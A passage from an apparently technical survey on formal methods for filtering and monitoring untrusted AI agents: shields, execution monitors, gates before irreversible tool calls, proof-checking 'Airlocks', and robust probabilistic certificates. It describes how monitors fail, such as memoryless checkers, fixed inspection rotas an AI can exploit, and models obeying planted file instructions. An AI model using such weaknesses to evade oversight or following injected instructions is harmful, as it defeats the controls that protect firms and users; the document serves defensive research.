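Formal verification has its own version of the safety filter, called a shield. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error, so they could explore without causing harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes how to build one. An engineer writes a model of the environment that includes only the features relevant to safety. For every state and action, a program then computes the risk of eventual failure if the agent takes that action and does its best to avoid failure afterwards. The shield allows only actions whose risk does not exceed a chosen threshold. In a game without chance, every risk is 0 or 1, and the actions with a risk of 0 are exactly those that keep the system in the safe set.

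The program does this computation once, before the agent starts, and stores the results for the shield to look up. The shield can look them up before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. For a language-model agent, removing the payment tool from its menu would be a pre-shield, and inspecting a finished payment request would be a post-shield. Inspection seems more practical for most tools, since a request can contain any text and nobody can list all the acceptable ones. If the AI is untrusted, a pre-shield also needs something outside the AI to enforce the list.

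Ramadge and Wonham developed the idea of a least restrictive filter in 1987, before shielding, in their theory of supervisory control. A supervisor in this theory observes the events a system produces and can disable only some of them. In the original payments game, the protocol can disable the granting of a credential, but it cannot disable the AI's scheduling of a transfer, which needs no approval, or the bank's execution of a scheduled transfer.

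In the payments game, a set of states is controllable if no event outside the protocol's control leads out of it and the protocol always has a move that stays in it. The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, so there is a single largest controllable set that contains no state in F. This is the safe set that the attractor algorithm found. A supervisor that disables only the moves leaving this set is the most permissive one possible.

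A most permissive supervisor may not exist if the objective is to make something happen. Suppose the firm requires the protocol to grant a credential eventually. The protocol may refuse any finite number of requests first. Whatever limit it sets on refusals, a higher finite limit would also be acceptable, so there is always a more permissive supervisor.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

This difference between avoiding an event and bringing one about also determines what a monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved a general limit on execution monitors, which observe the steps of a running program and terminate it if it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and operating system security kernels work this way. An execution monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other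 circumstances.

It follows that the monitor can enforce only policies with three features:

- The policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If a run has become unacceptable, no continuation makes it acceptable again. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't count on a later correction.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to stop it.

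Policies with these features, such as avoiding F, are called safety properties. A ban on leaking information is not a safety property. An email leaks a customer's bank balance if a different balance would have led to a different email, but the monitor has access only to the email that the program actually sends.

A firm can sometimes enforce a stricter policy instead. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. An automaton with two states, one for before the first file is read and one for after, can enforce this ban. It prevents messages from leaking the file's contents, but it also blocks harmless messages.

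An AI agent's monitor also needs this kind of memory. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to diagnose a failed software deployment. In one run, the agent selects an unreviewed version, records a review and then routes users' traffic to it. In another, it skips the review. Each action is on the permitted list, and the final one is the same in both runs, so a checker without memory can't allow the safe run and block the unsafe one. In a game, the two runs would lead to different states before the final action. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some existing systems check only individual tool calls and their arguments, while others also record earlier calls.

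A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, so the converse of Schneider's result is false. For example, the rule that no user may wait more than sixty seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation is definite once the sixty seconds have passed. But a monitor cannot enforce this rule by terminating the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

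The original payments game has the same problem. "Money never goes to the wrong account" is a safety property, but once a wrong transfer has been scheduled, halting the assistant does not stop the bank from sending it. The analyst therefore has to classify the policy and also check whether the system starts in the safe set.

Schneider points out that execution monitors are easy to combine. If several run together and any of them can terminate the program, they enforce all their policies. But filters that replace actions may conflict. One filter may have to recall a payment to protect the reserve account, while another has to leave the payment alone to protect a supplier. Either could succeed alone, but they can't both succeed. The analyst can avoid this conflict by putting both harms in one failure set and solving a single game.

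### Gates in front of irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to AI agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. A gate sees each proposed call before it takes effect and knows which earlier calls took effect. It can allow the call, block it or substitute another. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals leads to a violation. The gate must also be transparent, meaning that it never alters a sequence of calls that complies with the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a gate could block every call.

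Ray proves that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can tell from the history whether a violation has occurred. To analyze the gate's ability to detect violations, Ray models it as an automaton with a limited number of registers for data such as names, and counters for quantities such as the amount each recipient has received. The theorem excludes policies that no sequence of calls could satisfy. It also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray treats fallible answers separately.

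The policy has to be a safety property. If it isn't, some endless sequence of calls violates the policy even though every finite beginning of it could still be completed in a compliant way. When the AI proposes these calls one after another, the gate has to allow each one, because the AI might be carrying out a compliant sequence. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, which violates the policy. Choosing at random doesn't help, because transparency requires the gate to allow each of these calls with probability 1.

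Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment must eventually be confirmed. When the AI proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may block an AI that was about to confirm. A monitor that can delay actions avoids this problem by queuing the payment and releasing it when the confirmation arrives.

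A firm can avoid the problem in two ways. It can have the bank hold each payment in a queue, so that the AI's call is only a request and the irreversible step comes later. Or it can change the policy so that confirmation must come before payment. The new policy is a safety property, and a gate enforces it by blocking every payment that lacks a confirmation. Neither solution guarantees that an invoice gets paid, but no gate can guarantee that if the AI stops working.

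Ray's theorem also assumes that blocking is harmless. In the model, a blocked call has no effect on the outside world, so a gate that has prevented every violation so far can always prevent the next one by blocking everything, and it doesn't need to look ahead. In the original payments game, the gate does need to look ahead, because doing nothing in s2 leads to F. If harm can happen without a further call from the AI, the gate has to check each proposal against the safe set, not just for an immediate violation.

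### Policies that nobody can analyse in advance

A gate may be able to enforce a policy that its designers can't analyse. One basic check on a new policy is whether it could ever block anything. If it couldn't, it probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can perform this check for every policy if the policy language has two counters that a rule can raise, lower and compare with zero.

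The proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers. No algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine will ever halt. Ray turns each machine into a policy. Whenever the AI makes a certain call, the policy's automaton carries out one step of the machine, and it enters its bad state only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could determine whether the policy ever blocks a call could therefore also determine whether the machine halts. The gate can still enforce the policy easily, because it only has to carry out one step at a time.

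The check becomes possible if the rules are more limited. In the class of policies that Ray proposes, counters can only go up, and rules compare them with fixed numbers but never with each other. The rules for one recipient also can't depend on what another recipient has received. These limits make the number of cases finite. If the cap per recipient is 1,000 euros, counted in whole euros, the analysis needs the values from 0 to 1,000 and one more for "over the cap". The exact amount over the cap doesn't matter because the total never goes down. The analysis can also consider just one recipient, since the same rules apply to all of them.

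Many ordinary policies belong to this class, including spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A daily cap fits too, as long as each day gets a new counter and the clock is trustworthy. A rule that refunds must never exceed payments doesn't fit, because it compares two counters. For policies in this class, Ray shows only that the check needs at most polynomial memory, so it may still take exponential time.

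### The most permissive safe gate

Designers thus seem to have to choose between simple rules they can analyse and more precise ones they can't. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes leaving the difficult reasoning to the AI. With every tool call, the AI must submit a formal proof that the call respects a set of agreed constraints. A program called the Airlock checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

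The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the AI can't substitute an easier one. The statement covers every state consistent with what the Airlock has shown the AI. For each of these states, the model of the tool must include at least one possible outcome for the call, and every possible outcome must satisfy the constraints. Without the first requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically.

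Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints then hold at every moment, whatever calls and proofs the AI submits. They make four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The models include everything that the tools and outside events can do to the state.
- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it acceptable between calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

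The check does not depend on the AI's internal state, so it avoids the weakness in Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem.

In the main example, a travel agency's AI arranges a trip for a family. It may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel has the necessary rating, so the Airlock rejects the booking. Later, a malicious email asks for the passport, and the AI tries to send it. The Airlock rejects this call too, because the recipient is not the consulate. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email to block these actions.

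Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that, given the same models and information, every call a safe gate admits meets the Airlock's requirement, so no safe gate can be more permissive. They call a gate safe if every call it admits keeps the constraints satisfied, whichever possible state the call starts from. A fixed rule is often stricter. If the AI has to book three nights, a cap of 600 euros a night keeps the total below 2,000, but it also forbids spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the others, which totals only 1,900.

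If no algorithm can decide which calls satisfy the statement, every safe gate that makes its own decisions must reject some calls that do satisfy it. The Airlock only checks the proof it receives, so it can admit any call for which someone finds a proof. Safe calls without a proof remain blocked, so an AI that is bad at finding proofs will get less done but won't cause more harm.

This result concerns one call at a time, whereas the safe set depends on everything that could happen later. The two agree here because the Airlock's control routine can keep the constraints satisfied from any state that already satisfies them. The routine serves as the fallback policy, and the designers have to write the constraints so that it always has an action available to do this.

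Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the running jobs cost 60 euros an hour, and shutting them down takes up to half an hour. The contract requires the bill plus the cost of a shutdown to stay within 1,000, so the bill can reach 970 before the control routine has to begin a shutdown. Limiting only the bill to 1,000 would allow it to reach 999 with the jobs still running, when it may be too late to avoid overspending. If the AI wants to start more jobs and raise the cost to 100 euros an hour, it has to prove that at least 50 euros of the budget remain for a shutdown.

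## What changes when outcomes are random and their probabilities unknown?

In the games so far, every move had one certain result. With real tools, a command can time out halfway, and an approval system can occasionally let a wrong transfer through. It makes more sense to ask how likely harm is under the worst AI strategy than to treat such accidents as moves by the AI. If they counted as AI moves, a mistake that happens once in a million transfers would be a way to force harm, and hardly any useful state would be safe.

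### The probability of harm within a limited number of steps

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability with which any AI strategy can bring the system from state s into F within k steps. High values are now bad, whereas a high margin in the earlier games was good. The calculation again works backwards, this time from the end of the task:

V₀(s) = 1 if s is in F, and 0 otherwise

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

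Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. States in F keep the value 1, because failure is permanent. The maximum covers only the actions the filter permits. If the protocol also makes choices during play, the formula takes a minimum over those choices. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues prove in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control* that applying a rule of this kind N times gives the exact worst-case probability for N steps, even when some state variables are continuous. They state the result for a controller that must reach a target, and pure avoidance follows as a special case.

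Suppose the filter lets the payments assistant repeat an action that causes harm with probability 0.02 each time. The risk is 0.02 with one step left, 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 with two, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%, with ten. It reaches about 87% over a hundred steps, and with no limit on the number of steps, harm is practically certain. A guarantee of this kind must therefore include its horizon, the number of steps it covers.

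The most harmful strategy can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose the assistant also has a bolder action, which causes harm with probability 0.1 but otherwise makes the protocol halt the assistant. Using it immediately gives a 10% chance of harm. Repeating the first action nine times and using the bolder one on the last step gives a chance of 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.9, or about 25%. Baheri and Wei prove that, in their model of an agent, a strategy that uses the whole transcript or makes random choices can't do more harm than the best strategy that uses only the current state and the number of steps left.

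### Why small risks are hard to filter

When outcomes were deterministic, the filter could allow every action that kept the system in the safe set. A natural extension to random outcomes is to allow actions whose risk is below a threshold, as in the shield that Pranger and Könighofer describe. But that shield assumes the safest possible play after each action, which is the wrong assumption for an untrusted AI. With a threshold of 5%, the filter would permit the action with a 2% risk every time, because the assistant could always halt right after it. A hostile assistant would keep taking the action instead, and after ten steps its chance of causing harm would be 18.3%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a shield without memory ignores the risk already accumulated, so the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no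 longer holds.

Giving the filter a memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any tolerated risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which every filter either lets some agent exceed that risk or interferes with an agent that was within it.

Their counterexample can be restated in terms of payments. A coin toss decides whether the next invoice comes from supplier A or supplier B, and in either case the assistant can pay correctly or do harm. The tolerated risk of harm is 50%. An assistant that does harm only with A's invoices, or only with B's, is within the limit, but one that does harm with both exceeds it, because harm is then certain. When A's invoice arrives and the assistant is about to do harm, the filter has no information about what the assistant would have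 done with B's. A filter that permits harm in both cases is unsafe, and one that blocks harm in either case interferes with an assistant that was within the limit.

A cautious filter can assume that the agent would have acted as badly as possible in every branch that didn't occur. This is safe, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues it permitted the same actions as a filter that tolerates no risk.

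*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by having the agent commit in advance to how it will distribute its risk. The filter starts with a budget equal to the tolerated risk. With each action, the agent declares a budget for each state that could come next, and the filter accepts the action only if the expected next budget is no larger than the current one. In the supplier example, the assistant would have to assign the whole risk to A or to B, or split it, before the coin lands. The paper proves that the filter admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the declarations give the filter information about the other branches. The agent doesn't have to be honest, because the filter holds it to the budgets it declares.

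Baheri and Wei take a simpler approach. They fix a list of permitted actions for each state, then bound the risk of the worst sequence of permitted actions. This blocks some safe behaviour, but the filter doesn't have to track accumulated risk.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The recursion requires the probabilities P, but a firm usually has only logs from which to estimate them. If an action caused harm in 2% of the logged cases, its true probability of harm might be 3%. The risk over ten steps would then be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26.3%, instead of 18.3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found in experiments that filters that treated estimated probabilities as exact could violate the safety limit.

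States, actions and known probabilities make up a Markov decision process. In a *robust* Markov decision process, a set of possible distributions replaces each known one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which an opponent called nature picks the least favourable distribution from each set. Usually the agent wants a high reward and nature works against it. With an untrusted AI, the two are on the same side, because the protocol has to allow both for the worst AI and for the worst probabilities. The recursion therefore gains a second maximum:

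V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over distributions q in C(s, a), of the sum over s′ of q(s′) · V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)

C(s, a) is the set of distributions that the data have not ruled out for action a in state s. This calculation is called robust value iteration. In the example above, where the set includes probabilities up to 0.03, it gives 26.3%.

Nature chooses separately for every state and action in this formula, a property called rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026) writes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that assumptions of this type make it possible to compute optimal policies efficiently. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) points out that they also exaggerate the risk. Suppose a firm knows that the error rates of two tools add up to 4%, but not how the total is split. The rates could be 3% and 1%, or 1% and 3%. A rectangular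 model lets nature use 3% for both, even though the total would then be 6%.

### Modelling the environment and leaving out the agent

Probabilistic guarantees for language-model agents are new. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found only one study in its collection that treated safety probabilistically. That study, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), logs an agent's behaviour, reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts, and estimates how often the agent moves from one situation to another. For example, from a state with the stove off, a household agent turned it on in 31 of 184 transitions, or about 17%. Its monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls too low. Prompting household agents again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and they still completed about 80% as many tasks as before.

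These predictions are about one agent, and they are of little use against an AI that behaves well while the firm collects its logs and then changes its behaviour. Baheri and Wei (October 2026) use the same kind of yes-or-no facts, but they estimate only how the environment responds to each action and assume the worst case for which action the agent will choose.

Their actions are types of tool call, with one special action, HALT, that hands control to a human and ends the episode. They make four assumptions:

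- The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the rest of the transcript. This is the Markov assumption.
- An unsafe state is permanent.
- HALT is always available and leads to a safe end from every state that isn't already unsafe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

Each assumption restricts how an engineer can describe a system. In the original payments game, halting can't stop a scheduled transfer, so s2 violates the third assumption unless the engineer counts it as unsafe from the start. The first and fourth require the model to record every detail that matters. If deleting a temporary file and deleting a ledger both count as "delete", the probability of harm depends on which file the agent names, and one agent's logs are of little use for estimating that probability for another agent. The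 engineer can fix this by treating the two deletions as different actions. A human approver who responds to how persuasively the agent writes would be harder to describe.

### From logs to confidence sets

For each pair of state and action, the logs record the states that came next. The observed frequencies are an estimate of the true distribution, and the confidence set contains all distributions within a certain distance of that estimate.

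Calculating that distance is complicated because the agent chose its actions partly in response to earlier outcomes. Standard formulas assume a fixed number of observations, but if the agent kept calling a tool until the first error, for instance, the number of calls in the log would depend on when the error happened. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number n₀ for each combination before looking at any data, use exactly the first n₀ outcomes and throw away the rest. The formula then holds because whether an outcome counts is settled before it occurs.

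They measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. The radius of the set is

β = √( (2 / n₀) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

where m is the number of possible next states, R is the number of combinations with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets misses the truth.

The formula shows how much data the earlier example would need. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, there are 100 combinations to estimate, and δ = 0.05. Raising the probability of harm from 0.02 to 0.03 lowers the probability of the other outcome by 0.01, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.02. Reducing β to 0.02 takes about 41,500 observations of this one action in one state. With 10,000 observations, a harm probability of about 0.04 would still be consistent with the data, and the bound for ten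 steps would be about 34%. Halving β always takes four times as much data.

If the logs contain fewer than n₀ outcomes for a combination, its set contains every distribution over the possible next states. The method then treats an untried action that could lead straight to F as certain to do so, so it can block dangers that never appear in the logs. However, the engineer has to list the possible next states for each combination in advance. Omitting a state that can occur invalidates the guarantee, while including extra states only loosens the bound.

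Once the sets exist, the program can easily compute the second maximum in the recursion by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

### A bound for every controller behind the filter

Baheri and Wei's main theorem concerns a task of at most T steps that starts in state s₀. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of logs, no controller restricted to permitted actions reaches an unsafe state with probability greater than V̄_T(s₀). The chance that the logs are misleading is therefore at most δ, but misleading logs would affect every later episode. If the logs aren't misleading, the chance of harm in a single episode is at most V̄_T(s₀).

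The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the bound equals the true risk. If the bound is valid for k − 1 steps, it is also valid for k. This is because the worst controller's action is among the permitted ones and the true distribution is in the confidence set, so maximizing over both can't give a value below the true risk.

This argument holds whichever actions the filter permits, so a firm can use the same logs to design the filter and to certify it, which would normally risk overfitting. The search starts with every action permitted and forbids one action in one state at a time until V̄_T(s₀) is below the firm's risk limit. It gives priority to removals that keep the task achievable, but it doesn't always find the least restrictive filter.

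Blocking an action can change what an agent proposes next. Ray shows that data from an agent running without a gate may therefore not reveal how the same agent would perform behind one. The theorem's bound on harm avoids this problem because it covers every possible reaction to a block. The bound doesn't cover how much useful work the agent would still do, so the firm has to measure that with the filter in place.

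### Checking the certificate where the truth is known

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one within 16 steps, the nine cells in the middle are unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Since they set the probabilities, they could calculate the true worst-case risk, which is close to 1 without a filter.

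With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 0.10, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 0.072. This certificate was valid but eight times too high, since the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversary using the worst permitted strategy caused harm in about 1% of 40,000 episodes, which agrees with the exact figure. More data reduces the gap. For the same filter, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

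This caution also leaves fewer actions available. The filter forbade half of the available combinations of state and action. It would have forbidden only about a quarter if the method could have used all the data instead of discarding some to keep the sample sizes fixed.

The theorem allows up to 5% of datasets to be misleading, so a single success is weak evidence. The experiment therefore used 100 new datasets for each of two log sizes, built a filter from each dataset and calculated the filter's true risk. All 200 filters stayed within both their certificates and the limit of 0.10. The average true risk was 0.002 with 2,500 episodes per dataset and 0.008 with 12,000. The filters built from more data were riskier on average because their smaller confidence sets let them permit more actions. The average certified risk stayed at about 0.075.

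### Five filters from the same logs

In the simulated file system, an agent has to make an authorised change to a protected directory after obtaining confirmation. Harm takes at least two steps, such as giving itself access before confirmation and then writing. Baheri and Wei built five filters from the scripted agent's 4,000 harmless episodes, and repeated the comparison 200 times with different random numbers:

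| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate with 95% credibility | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Robust value iteration | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

Two of the five filters certified zero risk, but the adversary caused harm every time behind both. One certificate covered only the logged agent, so the adversary was outside its scope. The other was wrong because its filter treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. The logs contained no harm, so it set the probability of harm to zero. Ordinary use would not have revealed either failure, because a competent agent succeeded in 99% of its tasks behind all five filters.

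The first filter in the table was safe because it blocked nearly all unfamiliar actions, including harmless ones. Robust value iteration blocks unfamiliar actions only where they could lead to harm.

### Seven controllers and no unsafe outcome

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind one filter built from the scripted agent's logs. One controller was the scripted agent itself, and the other six were three small open-weight Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the agent read a file containing a planted instruction to do something harmful. When the filter blocked a call, the agent could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode.

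Without the filter, between zero and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes did. That result alone shows only that each controller's rate of harm with the filter is at most about 2%, with 95% confidence.

The filter affected the three models differently. At the less random setting, the 7-billion-parameter model did harm only when it met a planted instruction, which it carried out in 31 of 39 cases. The filter stopped all of these and left its success rate at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to give itself access before getting confirmation, but after a refusal it often went back to get the confirmation. A filter that halted the agent at the first forbidden call would have prevented this recovery. The smallest model opened every episode with the same forbidden call,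 never completed the task and always ended in a safe halt.

None of these models tried to defeat the filter, so the adversary in the five-filter comparison is the harder test of safety. The language models' results are further evidence that the certificate also holds for controllers that produced none of the logs, as the theorem implies.

### When the state leaves something out

The Markov assumption rarely holds exactly for a real agent. Two transcripts can give the same answers to every yes-or-no question and still differ in some way that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei show how to account for a small violation. Let η be the largest distance between the next-state distributions of any two transcripts that the model treats as the same state. Adding η to the radius of every confidence set restores the guarantee and raises the bound by at most Tη/2. The increase can be this large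 because a distance of η corresponds to moving η/2 of the probability from safe outcomes to harmful ones at each of the T steps.

Even a small η can require a large risk allowance. With ten steps and η = 0.02, the allowance can reach 0.10, equal to the entire risk limit in the grid study.

They also tested the assumption on the logs by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and action are known. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 testable combinations on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact "has confirmation" from the model, the test detected such dependence in 4 of 7 combinations.

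However, a clean result doesn't establish that η is small. The largest distance observed on the grid was 0.14, which may be noise, since shuffled data produced distances up to about 0.17. An engineer who took 0.14 as the tolerance would have to allow for an error in the probability of up to 16 × 0.14 / 2 = 1.12, which is more than any probability can be. The corresponding figure for the file system is 0.4. The engineer can't use logs of this size to justify a tolerance small enough to leave a useful bound, and so needs other reasons to believe that the list of facts is complete. Baheri and Wei accept that their test can show that a list is incomplete but never that it is complete. The test also misses any dependence on events further back, and extending it to cover them quickly exhausts the data. When they added the previous action, no combination on the grid had enough observations left.

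They chose the facts by hand for two environments they built, and it is unclear how well this would work for a real agent. The file system has only 96 available combinations of state and action, and the least-visited combination that met its quota had more than 9,000 observations. For an agent described by twenty facts, most combinations would have no data, and the filter would have to block any of these that might lead to harm.

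The theorem covers any controller, so the small size of the language models matters less for the theorem itself than for its assumptions. A much more capable AI is more likely to discover that a tool call can have an effect nobody listed, and the certificate doesn't cover unlisted effects.

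## Does it matter who moves first and who knows the other's strategy?

In the payments game, the assistant makes a request and then the protocol responds. But if a protocol can check only part of the AI's work, it has to choose which part before it has information about where the harm is, and the order of moves can determine the outcome.

As in the earlier example with two payments, suppose the AI tampers with one of two files, A or B, and the protocol has time to inspect only one before both go into use. An inspection always reveals tampering, and the protocol then restores the file.

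| Timing | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| The AI moves first, and the protocol sees which file it changed | 0 |
| The protocol fixes its choice first, and the AI knows it | 1 |
| Both choose at once, and the protocol flips a fair coin | 1/2 |

The protocol can't improve on the fair coin when both choose at once. If it inspects A with probability p, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − p by tampering with A and with probability p by tampering with B. The larger of these is at least 1/2. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, describe the same game with snowballs, where one player throws at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them. A single round has value 1/2.

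### Upper and lower values

Game theorists express the effect of timing with two numbers. The lower value is the probability of harm when the AI has to commit first, and the upper value is the probability when the protocol does:

lower value = max over AI choices, min over protocol choices, of the probability of harm

upper value = min over protocol choices, max over AI choices, of the probability of harm

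Without coin flips, the lower and upper values in the two-file game are 0 and 1. The lower value can never exceed the upper one because, for any AI choice a and protocol choice b, the harm from a against the protocol's best reply is at most the harm from a against b, which is at most the harm from the AI's most damaging reply to b.

If the two values are equal, it doesn't matter who moves first. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) says that such a game "has value". In the two-file game, each side can secure 1/2 by flipping a coin to choose its file, so both values become 1/2.

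The names "upper" and "lower" swap when the number measures safety instead of harm. For example, the protocol maximises the margin of the reserve account, so the lower value is the one where the protocol commits first. Checking who commits first is safer than relying on the names.

### Strategies that react, and how fast

Most tasks last many steps, so a strategy also determines how a player reacts. An *open-loop* strategy fixes every move in advance, like a printed inspection rota. A *feedback* strategy chooses each move from the current state.

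Suppose the AI must spend one step preparing a file before it can tamper with it in the next, and can have only one file prepared at a time. If the protocol can see which file is prepared, it can always inspect that file and prevent any harm. But if it inspects files in the fixed order A, B, A, B, an AI that knows the order can win by preparing A in the first step and tampering with it in the second, while the protocol is inspecting B.

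A *nonanticipative* strategy can react to the opponent's past and current moves, but not to its future moves. Formally, it is a map γ from the protocol's inputs over time to the AI's inputs over time. If two input signals of the protocol agree up to some time s, the AI's responses to them must also agree up to s. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) points out that feedback strategies and strategies that react with a delay both meet this definition.

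Control engineers usually give the nonanticipative strategy to the opponent. In *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), for instance, the environment knows the state and the controller's current input, while the controller knows only the state.

The formula for this arrangement can mislead. With V as the safety margin, it reads

V = min over γ, max over u, of the margin

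which looks as though the protocol has the last word. *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) describes the order in the same way: the opponent selects γ, and then the controller selects u. But γ is a rule for responding, not a move. In the two-file game, the rule "tamper with whichever file the protocol isn't inspecting" defeats both of the protocol's choices. Li and colleagues write out the equivalent order for a game in discrete steps, where the protocol moves first in every step:

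max over u₀, min over d₀, max over u₁, min over d₁, and so on

The two players can't both react instantly. If the AI always tampers with the file the protocol isn't inspecting, and the protocol always inspects the file the AI is tampering with, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, avoid this by giving both players a short delay. Each player's move then depends only on what the other did in earlier time intervals, so any pair of strategies produces exactly one course of play.

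### The cautious order for a protocol

A cautious analyst assumes that the protocol commits first and the AI responds. The reason, given in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), is that a guarantee that holds against an opponent with this advantage also holds against any opponent with less information.

When both players choose at once, the attractor algorithm from the turn-based game can miss states where the protocol can't guarantee safety. In the two-file game, it would leave the starting state out of the attractor because the AI has no single choice that succeeds against both inspections, but the protocol can't guarantee safety from there either. De Alfaro and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the states from which the protocol can be certain of avoiding F. It starts with all states outside F and repeatedly removes any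 state where the protocol has no single move that keeps play in the remaining set against every AI move. It also runs in linear time.

Assuming that the defender must act without seeing the attack can greatly reduce the calculated safety margin. Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*, measured this effect in a simplified power grid, where a controller uses a generator and a battery to keep frequency and power within limits. The defender chooses a safe set, and an attacker who has seen this choice divides a budget between disturbances to frequency and to power. The safety margin measures how far inside the set the controller can bring the system in the next step, on a scale where the largest permitted deviation is 1. The margin was 0.6436 if the controller could observe the disturbance and the attack before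 acting, and 0.1597, about three quarters smaller, if it could not. The set was safe in both cases.

An analyst can assume the favourable order of moves if the system enforces it. If the bank holds a transfer until the protocol responds, the protocol moves second. If the bank only notifies the protocol at the moment of payment, the protocol has no second move, even though it receives the same information.

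### Isaacs's condition

In some games the order makes no difference even without coin flips. Isaacs's condition identifies many of them. As before, let f(x, u, d) be the velocity of the system when the protocol's input is u and the AI's is d. The condition is that, for every state x and every vector p,

max over u, min over d, of p · f(x, u, d) = min over d, max over u, of p · f(x, u, d)

The vector p stands for any gradient the value function might have. If the condition holds, neither player benefits from seeing the other's current input, and under mild assumptions the game has a value.

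The reserve account satisfies this condition. Its balance changes at the rate u − d, where u is the recall rate and d the payout rate. Each side's best input is the same whatever the other does, so the worst case is a loss of one thousand euros an hour whichever side moves first. The condition holds whenever the velocity is the sum of one part that depends on u but not d and another that depends on d but not u.

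It fails if the effect of one input depends on the other. Suppose the AI can drain either of two accounts and the protocol can watch only one at a time. While the protocol watches the account being drained, recalls raise the total balance by one thousand euros an hour. While it watches the other account, the balance falls by one thousand an hour. Over eight hours, the firm loses eight thousand euros if the AI always sees which account the protocol is watching, and gains eight thousand if the protocol always sees which account the AI is draining.

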